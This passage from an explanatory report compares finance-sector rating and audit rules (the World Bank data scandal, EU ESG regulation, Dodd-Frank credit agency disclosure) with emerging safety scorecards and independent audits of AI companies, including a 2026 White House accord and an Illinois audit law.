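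Georgieva, who was running the International Monetary Fund by then, rejected the findings about her role and said she had never pressed staff to manipulate data. The Fund's board reviewed the case in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job. The dispute over her role does not affect the corrected ranks, which the Bank had published nine months before the law firm reported.

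WilmerHale also linked the Saudi changes to the country's importance to the Bank, including as a buyer of its advice. The World Bank was therefore rating governments that were also its shareholders and clients. It ended the Doing Business report in September 2021.

An outsider who recalculated China's total from the published scores and weights would have got the published total, because the data had been changed before the scores were calculated. To catch the changes, the outsider would have needed the local experts' original answers and a record of who had changed them and why. Similarly, if someone at an organization that rates AI labs softened a piece of evidence before the graders saw it, an outsider could not detect the change from the weights or the individual grades.

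A public change log would make such interference harder. SaferAI's quotations from company documents also help, since readers can compare them with the originals. Evidence that outsiders cannot look up, such as private test results, is the most exposed to unseen changes.

### What ESG and credit raters must disclose

The EU's Regulation 2024/3005 covers firms that provide ESG ratings in the EU and applies from 2 July 2026. It requires raters to explain how they rate, with different amounts of detail for different readers. It does not impose a single method, so ratings can still disagree because raters measure different things.

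- The public gets an overview of the method and the data sources. It also learns whether the rating measures risks to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one has to publish the weight of each.
- Customers and rated companies get more detail, including the main indicators and how the rater weights them.
- The European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises the raters, gets information about actual and potential conflicts of interest. It can fine a rater up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

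Under the ESG ratings regulation, a firm that issues ratings may not also sell consulting to companies or investors, although a separate company in the same group may. The firm must notify a company at least two working days before first issuing its rating, so that the company can point out factual errors. The regulation is too new for anyone to know whether it has improved ESG ratings.

This regulation might cover a firm that sold ratings of AI companies' governance to European investors, depending on what it rated. It probably would not cover a nonprofit's free scorecard, because it exempts ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. Copying these EU rules for AI ratings without changing that exemption would therefore leave out the Future of Life Institute.

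US credit rating agencies must publish data on how their ratings performed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that created those securities paid for the ratings. Congress tightened the law in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Registered agencies must now publish their methods and a history of their ratings, and explain the main assumptions and limits of each new rating. They must also publish default rates (the share of borrowers with each grade that failed to pay) and transition rates (the share that moved to another grade) over one, three and ten years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines the agencies every year.

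The SEC also bars an agency from rating a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its net revenue in the previous year. But borrowers still usually choose and pay the agency that rates them, so the rules limit the conflict of interest without removing it.

Research on the reforms is mixed. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that the act made ratings of company bonds more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings, including more poor ratings to companies that did not go on to default, and investors reacted less to downgrades. They suggest that agencies were protecting their reputations, since the public is more likely to blame an agency for missing a failure than for being too pessimistic. An AI safety rater might have the same incentive, because a harsh grade would hurt its reputation less than an A for a company that later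 causes a disaster.

Their data end in 2012, before the SEC's most detailed disclosure rules took effect, so the study is better evidence about the act's threat of legal liability than about published statistics. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), deHaan found that ratings of companies had become more accurate after the crisis, even though investors relied on them less. Neither study can isolate the effect of publishing performance statistics. The safest conclusion is that disclosure lets outsiders check ratings, but nobody has shown that disclosure alone improves them.

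### Outside auditors for AI companies

Washington's closest thing to a rule for AI evaluators is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

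President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as "nonbinding".

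Under these deadlines, the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common wording, six auditors could measure six companies against six different standards. All six could report that the controls work, but nobody could use those reports to rank the companies.

The governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that makes the state the first to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028. California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

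Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the law bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to describe the method and any conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The public will therefore learn more about these auditors' conflicts than scorecard publishers now have to disclose about the people who grade AI companies.

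The audits are still narrower in scope than a scorecard. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose a company called Rowan promises ten safeguards and operates nine, while another called Hawthorn promises two and operates both. An auditor would report a failure at Rowan and none at Hawthorn, but a scorecard would probably rank Rowan higher. Readers who treated a clean audit as a good safety grade would wrongly conclude that Hawthorn was the safer company.

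An auditor can also find things that a rater can't. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Raters could then use the auditor's published findings as evidence. If an auditor found that a company did not follow its whistleblowing policy, for example, a rater would not have to grade the policy on its wording alone.

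### Paying the auditor

Banning fees that depend on an audit's result does not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an auditor might still expect future work or access to depend on favourable findings. They want researchers to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend directly on the company they audit. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and public registers of conflicts of interest. They believe lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit.

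Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or rate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. These organisations could gain if audits became compulsory, but they would also have to follow the stricter rules the paper proposes.

The small number of leading AI companies makes some of these rules hard to apply. Other professions often become concerned when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the accord, all paying the same, would get 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and they suggest auditors could lower the share by taking on other kinds of client. An auditor could also publish how much of its income comes from each AI company.

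They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would supervise auditors but not the publishers of free scorecards. A government body that could withdraw a nonprofit's permission to criticise companies would raise obvious free speech problems, so disclosure rules seem to suit scorecards better than licences.

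### Which finance rules would carry over?

Most of the finance rules would work for AI safety scores even without a record of disasters. The main exception is the rule that agencies publish default rates.

| Finance rule | Needs observed failures? | Possible version for AI safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| Publish methods and weights | No | Include the weights inside domains, or say that none exist |
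| Separate rating from consulting | No | Don't sell help with the policies or tests that the score covers |
| Limit dependence on one client | No | Publish each rated company's share of the rater's income |
| Let the rated company correct facts | No | Show it the evidence before grading, but not the grades |
| Publish rating histories and transition rates | No | Keep every past grade in one file and mark changes in method |
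| Publish default rates for each grade | Yes | Use more frequent events, such as safeguards that outside testers break |

Eight companies appear in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. In the roughly seven months between editions, four of them dropped at least one overall grade, three stayed the same and one rose. These changes don't show that the grades were wrong, since both the companies and the panel had changed, but they are a reason for buyers not to rely on an old grade.

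Default rates are harder to replace. If 4 per cent of borrowers with a given grade default each year, an agency that rates 1,000 of them has 40 defaults to learn from. AI catastrophes are far too rare to give a safety rater comparable data.

Less serious incidents would provide more data if raters could see which company each one involved. The Illinois bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it exempts those reports from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly report, due from 2029, would contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Publishing incidents later with the companies' names, once they had fixed any weakness involved, would let outsiders compare incidents with grades, much as they compare defaults with credit ratings.
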